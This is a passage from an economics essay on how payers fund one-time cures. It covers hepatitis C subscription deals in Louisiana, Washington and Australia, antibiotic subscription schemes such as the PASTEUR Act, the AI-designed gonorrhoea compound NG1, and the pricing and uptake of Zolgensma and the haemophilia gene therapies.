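The estimated effect on deaths needs more caution. Deaths related to hepatitis C fell by 11% to 13% against the comparison group. The fall began in the quarter when the deal started, well before the pandemic, and deaths from heart disease, diabetes and unrelated cancers did not change. But the study counts all deaths from cirrhosis, liver cancer and two kidney conditions, whether or not hepatitis C caused them. A state like Louisiana has about 2,600 of these a year, so a 12% fall means roughly 300 fewer deaths a year. HHS OIG's *Less Than 25 Percent of Medicaid Beneficiaries With Hepatitis C Received Treatment* (2026), a report from the health department's inspector general, cites just over 11,000 hepatitis C deaths nationwide in 2023. Louisiana has at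 most about 2% of the country's cases, which suggests some 200 deaths a year. Death certificates miss some, but curing hepatitis C could hardly have prevented 300 a year. The paper describes its result as 300 to 400 fewer deaths over four years, and even that would be a large share of the state's hepatitis C deaths in that time.

The speed of the fall is also hard to explain. Flynn and colleagues think the state treated its sickest patients first, but the old rules already admitted patients with advanced scarring if they were sober. The sickest people who gained access in 2019 would therefore mostly have been those still using drugs or alcohol. Some of the fall may be real. The disease progresses slowly, so the full benefit should take a decade or more to appear.

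Liver transplants fell by 27% according to the paper's summary, but by 24% in the estimate with all controls. People on the waiting list had somewhat healthier livers, scoring 6.5% better on the usual measure, but the number joining the list did not clearly change. In February 2020, new national rules also began sending donor livers over longer distances, which could move transplants between states without any change in disease.

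Flynn and colleagues show that Louisiana's prescriptions diverged from those of other states after mid-2019, but they can't say which of the state's measures was responsible. Looser treatment rules and outreach would have raised prescriptions under any payment system, though perhaps not by as much. Auty, Shafer and Griffith (2021), in *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models and Implications for Access to Hepatitis C Medications*, suggest that the cap allowed the state to drop its restrictions. This seems likely, since officials had wanted to lift them in 2018 but could afford to do so only for patients who also had HIV. The pandemic adds to the doubt because it cut testing and treatment everywhere, possibly by different amounts in different states.

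The case that the programme paid for itself is stronger. Flynn and colleagues estimate that finding the undiagnosed would take about 1.4 million tests at $60 each, for a total of $83 million, and that the plan led to 20,200 extra prescriptions. Even if each patient fills three prescriptions, testing costs about $12,000 for each extra person treated. One study they cite found that curing a Medicaid patient saves $15,907 a year in other care.

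### Why Washington's deal did less

Washington signed a similar contract that began on the same day, and prescriptions hardly moved.

| | Louisiana | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and drug | Asegua, generic Epclusa | AbbVie, Mavyret |
| Length from July 2019 | 5 years | 4 years |
| Yearly cap | $35 million | $80.4 million |
| Patients treated for that sum in 2018 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| End of the limits based on liver scarring | 2019 | 2016 |
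| Prescriptions per 100,000 enrollees per quarter, year before and year after | 43, then 206 | 50, then 54 |

Elsisi used insurance claims through 2022 and found that the number of patients starting treatment in Washington fell relative to its synthetic control. The fall was no longer statistically significant when Elsisi compared Washington only with states that had strict pandemic rules.

Demand is part of the explanation. Washington had expanded Medicaid in 2014 and stopped restricting treatment by degree of liver scarring in 2016, so by 2019 it had already treated many waiting patients. Louisiana had restricted treatment for years, and many of its untreated patients knew they were infected. Washington also planned outreach to people who are hard to reach, with testing at needle exchanges and addiction clinics and promotional buses around the state, but Auty and colleagues report that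 the pandemic stopped all of it.

The contract probably mattered too. A state gets free drugs only after it reaches the cap, and until then each course costs money. At the list price, Louisiana's $35 million would buy about 1,460 courses, and the state soon passed that number. Washington State Health Care Authority's *Hepatitis C Medications* (2019) reports that the AbbVie contracts cut Washington's average cost per patient by about 40%, which would bring the 2018 figure of about $24,400 down to $14,600. If Washington paid that price up to the cap, it had to treat about 5,500 people in a year to reach it, compared with the 3,300 it treated in 2018. With prescriptions flat, it probably didn't get there, so each additional patient still cost the state thousands of dollars.

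Washington did reach its threshold later, and its Health Care Authority announced during fiscal year 2024 that the drug would cost the state a negligible amount for the rest of that year. In *Now is the time to treat hepatitis C*, the agency reported that the state had reached the threshold for a second year in a row and that nearly twice as many people were getting treatment as in 2019. Reported chronic cases fell by 58% from 2019 to 2023, although less testing can also lower that number. The drug becomes nearly free only late in the year, so the state has the strongest reason to find patients in the last few months.

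### Australia's lump sum and a US national plan

Australia had made a larger deal with several manufacturers in 2016, agreeing to spend about A$1 billion over five years and to treat as many people as came forward. The exact terms are confidential. Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson, in *Universal Medicine Access through Lump-Sum Remuneration* (2019), describe the payment as a lump sum because the companies bore the cost of treating extra patients. Australia did not restrict treatment by liver scarring or drug use, and it let family doctors prescribe the pills. More than 30,000 people started treatment in the first year. Fewer started each year after that, and by the end of 2020 the total was close to 90,000, a little under half of those infected. If the government spent what it had planned, each course cost around A$11,000.

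Australia's treatment numbers fell after the first year, as Louisiana's did. A subscription removes price as a barrier, and the remaining task is to find people who don't know they are ill, or who know but don't see a doctor.

Many people diagnosed with hepatitis C in the United States don't get treated. HHS OIG found that fewer than a quarter of Medicaid patients with the disease received the drugs within six months. More states have since removed their restrictions, but Stateline's *More states nix barriers to hepatitis C cure* (2026) reports that many people still go untreated. Infections and deaths are disproportionately common among American Indian, Alaska Native and Black people, who are also more likely to be on Medicaid.

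The Cure Hepatitis C Act would set up a national subscription for hepatitis C drugs. Senators Bill Cassidy, a liver specialist, and Chris Van Hollen introduced it in June 2025, after the Biden administration had endorsed a similar plan. Roll Call's *Immigration debate, upfront costs are hurdles for hepatitis C bill* (2026) describes a five-year agreement to buy unlimited treatment at a fixed price, along with testing and care for people in prison, on low incomes or without insurance. House members introduced their own version on 15 July 2026, with $5.5 billion for the drugs and $4.3 billion in grants, according to Highleyman's *House Members Introduce Bipartisan Cure Hepatitis C Act* (2026). The House version drops a clause in the Senate bill that excludes certain immigrants, which Democrats and community health centres had objected to. Excluding these immigrants makes little sense, since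 they can pass the virus to people whom the programme has paid to cure.

Neither version has become law. The obstacle, as it was for the states, is that the costs come years before the savings. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the savings at $6.6 billion over ten years, against nearly $10 billion of upfront spending. If the $6.6 billion is the gross saving, the bill costs about $3 billion over the ten years that count for the budget, and the larger savings come later. In August 2026 Cassidy said the CBO's estimate had stalled the bill, according to Roll Call's *Cassidy's hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026). He chairs the Senate's health committee but is retiring.

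### Who keeps the gain

*Paying for pharmaceuticals* (2022), by Kurt Brekke, Dag Morten Dalen and Odd Rune Straume, analyses two-part tariffs for drugs, which combine a fixed fee with a low price per unit. According to Flynn and colleagues' summary, a sole supplier can take the whole gain through the fee. When several companies sell similar drugs, a large payer can threaten to exclude one of them, so the companies undercut each other until the payer keeps the gain.

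In a hypothetical example, a payer covers 10,000 people with a disease. The value of a cure is spread evenly from nothing to $100,000 per person, because some people are much sicker than others. The cure costs almost nothing to make. If one company sells it at a single price per course, it earns most by charging $50,000, and the payer treats only the half of patients for whom the cure is worth at least that much. With a fixed fee, the payer treats everyone.

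| How the payer buys | Patients treated | Seller receives | Payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per course, one seller | 5,000 | $250 million | $125 million |
| Fixed fee, one seller | 10,000 | up to $500 million | possibly nothing |
| Fixed fee, several equal sellers | 10,000 | little more than production costs | nearly $500 million |

If the payer can still buy by the course, it will refuse any fee above $375 million, because a higher fee would leave it worse off. The seller can get up to $125 million more than it would by selling by the course.

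Louisiana was close to the case in the last row of the table, since three companies were selling similar drugs by 2019. AbbVie beat Gilead and Merck for Washington's contract, according to Scientific American's *Pharma Sells States on "Netflix Model" to Wipe Out Hep C*. But competition did not push the price down to production cost. Louisiana offered the winner its full 2018 spending on the drugs, so it gained extra treatment rather than savings. Asegua, which won, probably earned more from the state than it would have by sharing the market with its rivals.

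A company with a new cure would start in the middle row, where it could earn more from a subscription than from selling each course, while the payer treats everybody at once. The company would also receive a steady yearly fee instead of the surge and collapse in revenue that Gilead went through. Spreading the cost over five years makes the bill easier for the payer to manage. Payer turnover matters less as well, because treating somebody who will change insurer next year adds nothing to the bill, though an insurer with high turnover will still agree only to a smaller fee. During the contract, the company gains nothing from new infections, so there is less reason to worry that it might want the disease to persist.

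Public payers have so far signed subscription deals when they had several suppliers to choose from. A state that can't find $500 million won't pay it, however much the cure is worth, and a sole supplier may prefer to sell at a high price to the payers that can afford it, as Gilead did in 2014. Under an exclusive contract, the runner-up may also lose nearly all its sales in a state for years. A company that expects to arrive third with a cure might therefore not develop it, and without a second and third company the payer loses its bargaining power. The developer also has to spend its money before it knows the fee, a problem that advance commitments are meant to address by fixing the payment before the drug exists.

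### Paying for an antibiotic to stay on the shelf

Antibiotics are one-time cures, but a new one is usually a poor investment. Patients take it for only a week or two. Old antibiotics cost very little and still work for most infections, so few patients need the new drug, and doctors rightly reserve it for them. If 5,000 patients a year needed a new antibiotic and each course earned $10,000, sales would be $50 million a year, while the trials cost about as much as those for any other drug. Achaogen, a US company, filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its antibiotic plazomicin. *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), from Senator Young's office, says that many similar companies have also filed for bankruptcy. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year.

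An antibiotic is worth most when few people are taking it. It protects people who might need it later, but selling it by the course earns the manufacturer nothing for that protection. The usual objection to cures, that a cured patient stops buying, matters little for antibiotics because infections keep bringing new patients.

England has been paying for antibiotics by subscription since July 2022. It began with two drugs for infections that resist older antibiotics, Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS), estimated how many QALYs each drug would bring to the health service as a whole. It tried to include benefits beyond those to the patients treated, such as the infections they don't pass on and the value of having a reserve when other antibiotics fail. The NHS then agreed to fees of up to £10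 million a year for each drug, regardless of how much hospitals use. The contracts ran for three years, and the NHS could extend them to ten. In 2024 the scheme grew to cover the whole United Kingdom, and a points system replaced the long NICE assessments. A drug's score puts it in one of four payment bands, from £5 million to £20 million a year.

So far, the NHS has shown that it can put a value on an antibiotic it hopes not to use, and that large companies will accept the fee. It can't yet show that the fee leads to new antibiotics, because both companies had finished developing their drugs before the scheme began. The fee of £10 million a year is also too small to pay for a new antibiotic by itself. Britain accounts for only 2% to 3% of the world's spending on medicines, though, and if every country paid in proportion, the same drug would earn between £330 million and £500 million a year.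 The fee is about the right size for Britain, but few other countries pay anything similar.

A US subscription program would make the largest difference. Under the proposed *PASTEUR Act of 2026*, as introduced in the House, the government would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each drug, adjusted for inflation, for ten years or until a generic goes on sale, whichever comes first. To qualify, a drug would have to treat an infection on the government's list of serious threats and meet an unmet need. Officials would score it on how much it helps patients, how new it is and how it benefits public health. The company would have to keep the drug available, track resistance and submit a plan for its proper use.

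The government would subtract the drug's US net sales from its payment. If a contract is worth $100 million a year and US net sales are $30 million, the government pays $70 million. If the company pushes sales up to $40 million, the government pays $60 million and the company gains nothing, so it has no reason to encourage overuse until sales exceed the value of the contract. Hospitals still pay for each course. For an antibiotic, this is better than Louisiana's arrangement, where a free drug was supposed to encourage as much use as possible.

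At the 10% discount rate used earlier for drug investors, ten years of payments are worth from about $460 million to $1.8 billion. The lower sum would not cover the cost of many drugs, but the higher one would cover a good many. Senator Bennet's office (2026) puts the whole programme at $6 billion, enough for ten years of payments for eight drugs at the minimum or two at the maximum.

Congress has considered versions of the PASTEUR Act since 2020 but has never held a floor vote on it, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. The current bipartisan versions were introduced in the House in February 2026 and in the Senate in June.

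### An antibiotic designed with AI

Researchers have had some of their clearest early successes with AI in antibiotics, partly because a laboratory can quickly test whether a molecule kills bacteria. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), by Aarti Krishnan, Melis Anahtar and colleagues at MIT, describes NG1, a compound designed to treat gonorrhoea. The team used a trained model to predict which of about 45 million chemical fragments would kill the bacterium. Two generative programs then built some seven million complete molecules around one promising fragment. Further screening cut these to about 1,000, from which the team chose 80 to make. Chemists could make only two. One of them, NG1, killed the bacteria in the laboratory and reduced a drug-resistant infection in mice. It seems to block a protein that the bacterium needs to build its outer membrane and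 that existing antibiotics don't target.

Phare Bio, a non-profit company, has taken on the next step, which is to turn NG1 into a drug that doctors could test in people. Philanthropists and ARPA-H, a US government agency for risky medical research, fund the company. In 2024 ARPA-H promised it up to $27 million for antibiotics designed with AI. That should be enough to prepare candidates for trials, but not to carry one through the large trials that approval requires. Non-profits sometimes pay for those too. For example, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership sponsored the final trial of zoliflodacin, a single-dose treatment for gonorrhoea.

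AI made the search for NG1 much cheaper but did not change the number of courses a company could sell. A cure for resistant gonorrhoea is a single dose or a few days of pills, and doctors would want to keep it in reserve. But drug-resistant gonorrhoea is on the US government's list of urgent threats. If NG1 is approved and Congress has passed the PASTEUR Act by then, its owner could apply for subscription payments of at least $75 million a year.

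## Gene therapies that compete with lifelong drugs

A one-time cure is harder to sell when patients already take a lifelong drug that works. Gilead's hepatitis C pills, by contrast, replaced a treatment that often failed, and new antibiotics are for patients whom older ones no longer help. A gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy has sold more than $1 billion a year since 2021 despite competing with lifelong drugs. Companies launched three gene therapies for haemophilia between 2022 and 2024 but have already given up on two.

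### A single infusion for spinal muscular atrophy

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that affects roughly one baby in 10,000. These babies lack a working copy of the gene SMN1, which makes a protein that the nerves controlling the muscles need to survive. A backup gene, SMN2, supplies a little of the same protein, and people with more copies of it have milder disease. Babies with the most common form develop symptoms before six months. Without treatment they never sit up, and most die or need permanent help with breathing before they are two. Dead nerve cells don't grow back, so delaying treatment by even a few weeks can leave a child unable to walk.

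Zolgensma delivers a working SMN1 gene inside an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus with its own genes removed. The infusion takes about an hour. The new gene mostly stays in the cell's nucleus as a separate loop of DNA. Dividing cells would gradually lose the loop, but nerve cells don't divide, so one dose can last for years. In a trial of 22 babies with the most common form of SMA, 20 were alive without permanent ventilation at 14 months, compared with about a quarter of untreated babies in earlier records. Children do best when treated before symptoms appear, and every US state now screens newborns for SMA.

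Two lifelong drugs treat the same disease by making SMN2 produce more protein. Biogen's Spinraza, approved in 2016, is injected into the spinal fluid, first in closely spaced doses and then every four months. Roche's Evrysdi, approved in 2020, is a daily syrup or tablet.

### How long Zolgensma takes to pay for itself

Novartis launched Zolgensma in May 2019 at a list price of $2.125 million, then the highest of any drug. Spinraza cost $125,000 a dose at launch, or $750,000 in the first year and $375,000 in each later year. Roche charges for Evrysdi by the milligram, so the yearly cost rises with the child's weight until it reaches $340,000 at 20 kilograms. The table shows the total list price of each drug for a child treated from birth, using typical weights for healthy children.

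| Years of treatment | Spinraza, total cost | Evrysdi, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750,000 | $95,000 |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 5 | $2.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 8 | $3.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 10 | $4.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Years to reach Zolgensma's $2.125 million | 4.7 | 8.2 |

Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the break-even time to 5.1 years against Spinraza and 9.4 years against Evrysdi. A commercial insurer that loses 21.5% of its members each year never breaks even. The Spinraza spending it avoids is worth only about $1.5 million, however long the child lives. Insurers mostly paid anyway, though some imposed strict conditions at first. Refusing treatment to a dying baby is hard to defend, and Medicaid, which covers a large share of American children, generally has to cover approved drugs.

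The calculation assumes that children who get Zolgensma need no other drug, but some do. Several of the ten children who received the full dose in the first trial and joined its long-term follow-up later took Spinraza. Biogen has run a trial of Spinraza in children who responded poorly to Zolgensma. Novartis's sales reports don't give the share of patients who add another drug. If 30% did, and they all started it right away, Zolgensma would break even with Spinraza after 7.1 years instead of 4.7, and with Evrysdi after 10.9 years instead of 8.2.

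### Sales of the three drugs

Sales of all three are worldwide, in billions of dollars, with Evrysdi's converted from Swiss francs.

| Year | Zolgensma | Spinraza | Evrysdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.4 | 2.1 | – |
| 2020 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2021 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Zolgensma sold about $1.2 billion again in 2025. Its sales never surged and collapsed as Gilead's did, because it had only a small patient backlog. The US label limits it to children under two. The European licence has no age limit but gives doses only for patients weighing up to 21 kilograms, so it is a treatment for young children there too. When sales fell 5% in the third quarter of 2025, Novartis attributed the drop to fewer new SMA cases, in a release carried by 1stOncology. Sales recovered in the next quarter on demand from newly diagnosed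 patients, according to finanzen.at. The Goldman Sachs analysts recommended this kind of steady supply of new patients.

The lifelong drugs still sell more, with nearly three-quarters of the market between them in 2024, largely because they treat the older children and adults whom Zolgensma could not. Their makers have kept improving them. Biogen launched a high-dose Spinraza in 2026, and patients have switched to it faster than the company expected, according to 1stOncology's *Biogen reports strong second quarter 2026 results* (2026). Spinraza's sales were $402 million that quarter, partly because buyers were stocking up on the new version. Third-quarter sales rose 23% to $461 million (康, *百健第三季財報超預期 新藥挹注銷售全年EPS預期收窄*, 2026).

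Novartis (2026) says that more than 5,500 patients have received Zolgensma. By mid-2026 the company had sold about $8.3 billion of it, including a newer version for older patients. That is roughly $1.5 million per patient, about 70% of the list price, although the patient count probably includes children who got free doses or took part in trials.

Novartis has not clearly made money on Zolgensma. In 2018, a year before the drug was approved, it paid $8.7 billion for AveXis, the small company that developed it. Discounted at 10% a year, all sales to mid-2026 were worth about $5.4 billion at the time of the purchase, before subtracting any costs. Gilead's hepatitis C drugs, by contrast, brought in more in one year than Gilead had paid for Pharmasset. But AveXis's shareholders got $8.7 billion for a company with nothing on the market, and a start-up deciding whether to develop a cure would look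 at that large reward.

### The tumours reported in 2026

In November 2026 Novartis disclosed that nine people had developed tumours after treatment with Zolgensma (Gardner, 2026, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*). The FDA (2026) announced an investigation. Three of the tumours involved GLI1, a gene that can cause cancer when it is overactive, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026). In two of them, DNA from Zolgensma had inserted into or just ahead of that gene. The FDA still judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

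Nine cases among 5,500 patients is about one in 600. At ordinary childhood rates, a group this size would have about four cancers of any kind over three or four years, so the count alone is weak evidence that the therapy causes cancer. The misplaced DNA is much stronger evidence. For a baby with severe SMA, this risk is small compared with the risk of going untreated. But Evrysdi is now an alternative, and a family can stop giving the syrup if a danger comes to light, which isn't possible with a one-time infusion.

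### Three gene therapies for haemophilia

In people with haemophilia, blood clots too slowly. Those with haemophilia A lack a clotting protein called factor VIII, and those with the rarer haemophilia B lack factor IX. People with severe haemophilia have less than 1% of the normal level and bleed into their joints without any injury, which gradually destroys the joints. For decades patients prevented this by injecting the missing factor into a vein, often several times a week. The gene therapies use a virus called AAV to carry a factor gene into liver cells, which then release the protein into the blood.

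| | Roctavian | Hemgenix | Beqvez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Haemophilia A | Haemophilia B | Haemophilia B |
| Seller | BioMarin | CSL Behring | Pfizer |
| US approval | June 2023 | November 2022 | April 2024 |
| US list price | $2.9 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Paying patients | A few dozen at most | Dozens a year, not hundreds | None |
| What happened | Withdrawn in 2026 | Outlasted the other two | Dropped in February 2025 |

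Roctavian's sales were $26 million in 2024 and $36 million in 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioMarin pulls hemophilia gene therapy Roctavian*. BioMarin had at first projected $100 million to $200 million, according to MedPath's *BioMarin to Divest Roctavian Gene Therapy Following Commercial Struggles*. Including the few million dollars from 2023, sales through 2025 totaled about $65 million, enough for 23 patients at the full US price and somewhat more at European prices. After scaling back to three countries in 2024, BioMarin hoped to cut direct costs to $60 million a year from 2025 and make the drug profitable by the end of 2026, but 2025 sales were far below that cost target.

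BioMarin looked for a buyer for Roctavian, found none and announced the drug's withdrawal in February 2026, taking charges of about $240 million. BioMarin (2026) said the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness. The National Bleeding Disorders Foundation's *BioMarin Pulls Roctavian Hemophilia A Gene Therapy from US Market* (2026) reported that supplies would last until the end of May. Haemophilia A now has no gene therapy on sale, according to Fritsma Factor's *BioMarin Withdraws Roctavian*.

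Pfizer's record may be more discouraging for anyone planning a cure. It dropped Beqvez ten months after US approval, before any paying patient had received it. A few weeks earlier, it had returned the rights to a haemophilia A gene therapy to its partner Sangamo, though that therapy had just succeeded in its final trial.

### Why so few patients wanted them

Roctavian's effect fades. In its main trial of 134 men, average factor VIII activity was about 42% of normal after one year and about 23% after two, and it kept falling. Most of the men still bled far less than before, because even 5% of normal prevents most spontaneous bleeding, but nobody knew how long that would last for a 30-year-old. The FDA had worried about how long the effect would last in 2020, when it refused to approve the drug until BioMarin had two years of data.

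Roctavian's fading effect also weakens the financial case for payers to cover it. Its main rival, Roche's Hemlibra, launched at about $482,000 for the first year and $448,000 for each year after that. At those prices, Roctavian would pay for itself in 6.4 years if it kept working for every patient, or in about 7.5 years if 5% of patients returned to regular treatment each year.

But fading effects can't explain the poor sales of gene therapies for haemophilia B. In Hemgenix's main trial of 54 men, average factor IX activity was about 36% of normal after five years, almost the same as after two. Hemgenix still sold slowly, and Beqvez did not sell at all.

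The treatment is unpleasant. Most Roctavian patients need steroids, sometimes for months, to protect the liver from their own immune response. BioMarin tells doctors to test the liver every week for at least 26 weeks and advises patients not to drink alcohol for at least a year. Men with antibodies to the virus that delivers the gene can't have the drug. These burdens put people off, but Zolgensma has similar ones. Babies who receive it take steroids for about two months or longer, and the label warns of fatal liver failure. Parents accept this because the alternative is so much worse, but the same steroids are hard to justify for an adult whose condition is already under control.

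The most convincing explanation is that the existing drugs are good. Hemlibra is an antibody that does factor VIII's job of bringing two other clotting proteins together. Patients inject it under the skin as seldom as once every four weeks. In one trial, more than half of the patients taking it had no bleeds that needed treatment. Its sales were about $5.1 billion in 2024, nearly 200 times Roctavian's. Hemlibra doesn't work in haemophilia B, so it can't be the whole explanation either. But factor IX lasts longer in the blood than factor VIII, and many men with haemophilia B need an infusion only every week or two.

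A patient choosing between Hemlibra and Roctavian would swap about 13 injections a year for months of steroids and an uncertain number of years without treatment. The infusion would also leave him with antibodies to the virus, so he probably couldn't have a better gene therapy of the same type later. Waiting would do him little harm and might well get him a better product, whereas a baby with SMA loses nerve cells every week.

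The savings also go mostly to the insurer. Replacing Hemlibra saves an insurer some $448,000 a year, while the patient saves very little because insurance covers most of the cost of either treatment. The insurer's savings supported a price of nearly $3 million, but they gave the patient little financial reason to have the infusion. BioMarin's promise to refund insurers if the effect faded didn't help the patient either.

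Treatment centres were a smaller obstacle. A hospital has to screen for antibodies, prepare the virus and organise months of blood tests for what may be its only patient. In January 2026, two and a half years after approval, a Michigan man became the first person in his state to receive Roctavian outside a trial. Many US haemophilia centres also pay for staff out of the margin they earn on clotting factor, which they buy at a discount under a federal programme, so each cured patient reduces their income. This is another case of the replacement effect, though it is unclear whether it affects the advice doctors give.

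Insurers' rules did delay access to Roctavian. By 2024 it had reimbursement in only the United States, Germany and Italy, and the first German patient treated outside a trial received it about a year after European approval. Yet sales were tiny even in those three countries. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports that, across the field, only a few products have seen strong adoption even when insurers cover them.

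Roctavian's fading effect, the steroids and the quality of its rivals are problems with the product, while slow reimbursement and the clinics' lost income are problems with payment. A better payment system would have brought Roctavian to a few more countries sooner, but it would not have made many men want it. Insurers were willing to pay for Zolgensma, which had a similar price and similar side effects.

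### Does a one-time price pay the maker too much?

Some economists worry instead that when a one-time treatment does sell, its maker is paid too much. Garrison, Jiao and Dabbous argue in *Value-Based Pricing for Patent-Protected Medicines Over the Product Life Cycle* (2023) that the usual way of setting a fair price leads to this overpayment. Dabbous has worked for Novartis's gene therapy business, so the argument is unlikely to be motivated by hostility to gene therapy.

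The usual formula for a fair price adds up lifetime savings and health gains, but mostly leaves out the drop in a lifelong drug's price when exclusivity ends. The maker of a lifelong drug therefore collects the fair price for only some of the years in which patients benefit, while the maker of a one-time treatment collects it upfront for all of them.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis can create an unlevel playing field*, from the research arm of the investment bank Leerink, illustrates this with a drug whose fair price is $5,000 a year and whose lifetime benefit to a patient is worth $150,000, the price of 30 years of treatment. If the drug has 12 years of exclusivity, a patient who starts in the first year brings the maker $60,000, or 40% of that value, while one who starts in the last year brings in $5,000, or 3%. The average across all 12 years' new patients is about 22%. The maker of a one-time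 treatment with the same benefit gets the full $150,000 from every patient, whether treated in the first year or the last.

Garrison and colleagues point out a second odd result. If the maker of a lifelong drug were free to set its price according to the years of protection left, the price would rise as expiry approached. In Leerink's example, which here assumes that copies are free, the maker would need to collect $150,000 from each patient before expiry. That is $12,500 a year with 12 protected years left, $25,000 a year with six, and the full $150,000 with one. No payer would agree to that last price, since it could wait a year for the copies. But a milder version of this incentive may help explain price increases late in a drug's life, which look unjustified to the public.

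A comparison with Evrysdi shows how the argument applies to Zolgensma. Suppose both drugs keep the list prices used above and cheap copies of Evrysdi arrive in 2035, roughly when its main patents expire.

| Child born in | Years until copies | Evrysdi's maker receives | Zolgensma's maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | $4.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 2026 | 9 | $2.4 million | $2.1 million |
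| 2030 | 5 | $1.0 million | $2.1 million |
| 2034 | 1 | $0.1 million | $2.1 million |

For a child born in 2021, Evrysdi, the lifelong drug, earns nearly twice as much as Zolgensma. Zolgensma earns more for children born from about 2027 onwards, and more than 20 times as much for those born in 2034. Averaged over the 14 birth years, Evrysdi brings in $1.9 million per newborn, and Zolgensma earns only about 10% more. That gap grows to about a third if each child's payments are discounted at 3% a year from birth, because Novartis is paid at once. The anomaly is real but fairly small here, because Novartis priced Zolgensma well below what a lifetime of Evrysdi would cost at the brand price.

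It could become much larger after 2035. If a year's supply of generic Evrysdi cost $10,000, 70 years of it would have a present value of about $290,000. A payer that still compared Zolgensma with Evrysdi's old brand price would overpay by millions. A payer that used the generic price would offer $290,000, plus something for any extra health and for sparing families a daily medicine. Copies of Zolgensma may never appear, so cheap Evrysdi would be what kept its price down.

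Novartis's share of the gain does look high. In 2019 ICER valued Zolgensma at between about $1.2 million and $2.1 million per child. Novartis receives about $1.5 million, so it keeps at least 70% of that value, compared with 22% for the lifelong drug in Leerink's example. Whether 70% is too much depends on what it takes to get such drugs developed. Garrison and colleagues say that a share this high may or may not be efficient, but that it could draw research away from valuable lifelong drugs. *Achieving dynamic efficiency in pharmaceutical innovation* (Woods, 2024) proposes a way to set the share that accounts for a drug's value after its patents expire and for the other care that the spending displaces.

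Haemophilia is a reason for caution about correcting the anomaly. By the same reasoning, BioMarin stood to keep a generous share of the gain from each patient, yet total sales of its haemophilia treatment were only about $65 million. A rule that cut the price of every one-time treatment, as ICER's shared-savings methods would, might suit Zolgensma, but it would make the cost of drugs that sell to few patients even harder to recover.

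### Which one-time treatments get paid for

At list prices, Zolgensma and Roctavian took similar times to pay for themselves, 4.7 to 8.2 years for Zolgensma and 6.4 for Roctavian. They differed much more in what a patient gained over the best lifelong drug. For a baby with SMA in 2019, the alternative to Zolgensma was a lifetime of spinal injections, and any delay in treatment did permanent harm. The alternative to Roctavian for a man with haemophilia in 2023 was a monthly injection that already prevented most bleeds.

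That gap can close while a cure is still in development. BioMarin first gave Roctavian to patients in 2015, when the usual treatment for severe haemophilia A was an infusion every two or three days. By the time Roctavian won US approval, Hemlibra had been on sale to most of these patients for almost five years. A company planning a one-time cure has to guess how good the lifelong drugs will be eight or ten years later, and their makers have good reason to keep improving them. Haemophilia patients have benefited from the better drugs, even though the gene therapies failed.

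Novartis is now running something close to a test of the explanation. In November 2025 the FDA approved Itvisma for patients aged two and over. It delivers the same gene in the same virus, but by a single injection into the spinal fluid. The European Commission approved it in 2026 (Pinching, 2026, *Novartis receives European Commission approval for Itvisma for spinal muscular atrophy*). The dose doesn't depend on weight, so adults can have it too. Many of the people it is meant for already take Spinraza or Evrysdi, so their choice looks more like that of a man on Hemlibra than that of a newborn's parents. The benefit is also modest. In the main trial, children and teenagers who hadn't been treated before gained about 2.4 points on a 66-point scale of movement, compared with 0.5 after a sham procedure.

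Early sales are good. Combined sales of Zolgensma and Itvisma were $68 million higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase, almost all from Itvisma, is about as much as Roctavian earned in its whole time on the market. Novartis expects Itvisma to reach around $2 billion a year, according to AlphaSense's *Novartis Inc Earnings* (2026). If it does, many patients will have given up an effective lifelong drug for a fairly small gain, and Roctavian's failure will look more like a result of its fading effect and months of steroids. Concern about tumours may make sales a poor test of this, though. The FDA has had no reports of tumours after Itvisma, but it says the risk applies to both products, and adults who are stable on a daily tablet can wait for the investigation to finish.

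## One-time gene editing for high cholesterol and swelling attacks

Haemophilia gene therapies sold badly, probably because patients' lifelong drugs already worked well. But companies are developing one-time treatments for other conditions that lifelong drugs control, including high cholesterol and hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes sudden swelling. These treatments use gene editing, which changes the patient's DNA at a chosen place.

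### Editing a gene inside the body

With Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment on the market, doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, send them to a factory for editing, and give the patient chemotherapy before returning the cells. The newer treatments edit genes inside the liver, so they need only an infusion into a vein.

The infusion contains tiny balls of fat called lipid nanoparticles, which liver cells readily absorb. The particles carry two kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA gives the cell instructions for making an editing protein, and guide RNA leads that protein to the matching stretch of DNA. In standard CRISPR, the protein cuts the DNA, and the cell's imperfect repair usually breaks the gene. Base editing, which Verve Therapeutics uses, changes one letter of the DNA without cutting through both strands. The particles and RNA soon disappear, but the change to the DNA stays, and cells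 pass it on when they divide.

The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from monkeys. *动物实验显示：CRISPR疗法实现一次输注三年控脂* (刘, 2026) describes a Verve study of ANGPTL3, a gene whose protein slows the removal of fat from the blood. The edit was present in 63.0% of the monkeys' liver DNA seven weeks after one infusion, and in 63.9% after three years. The protein was still about 94% below its starting level. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, were 43% lower, but LDL ("bad") cholesterol was only 13% lower in these animals, which started with normal blood fats.

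### Intellia's infusion for swelling attacks

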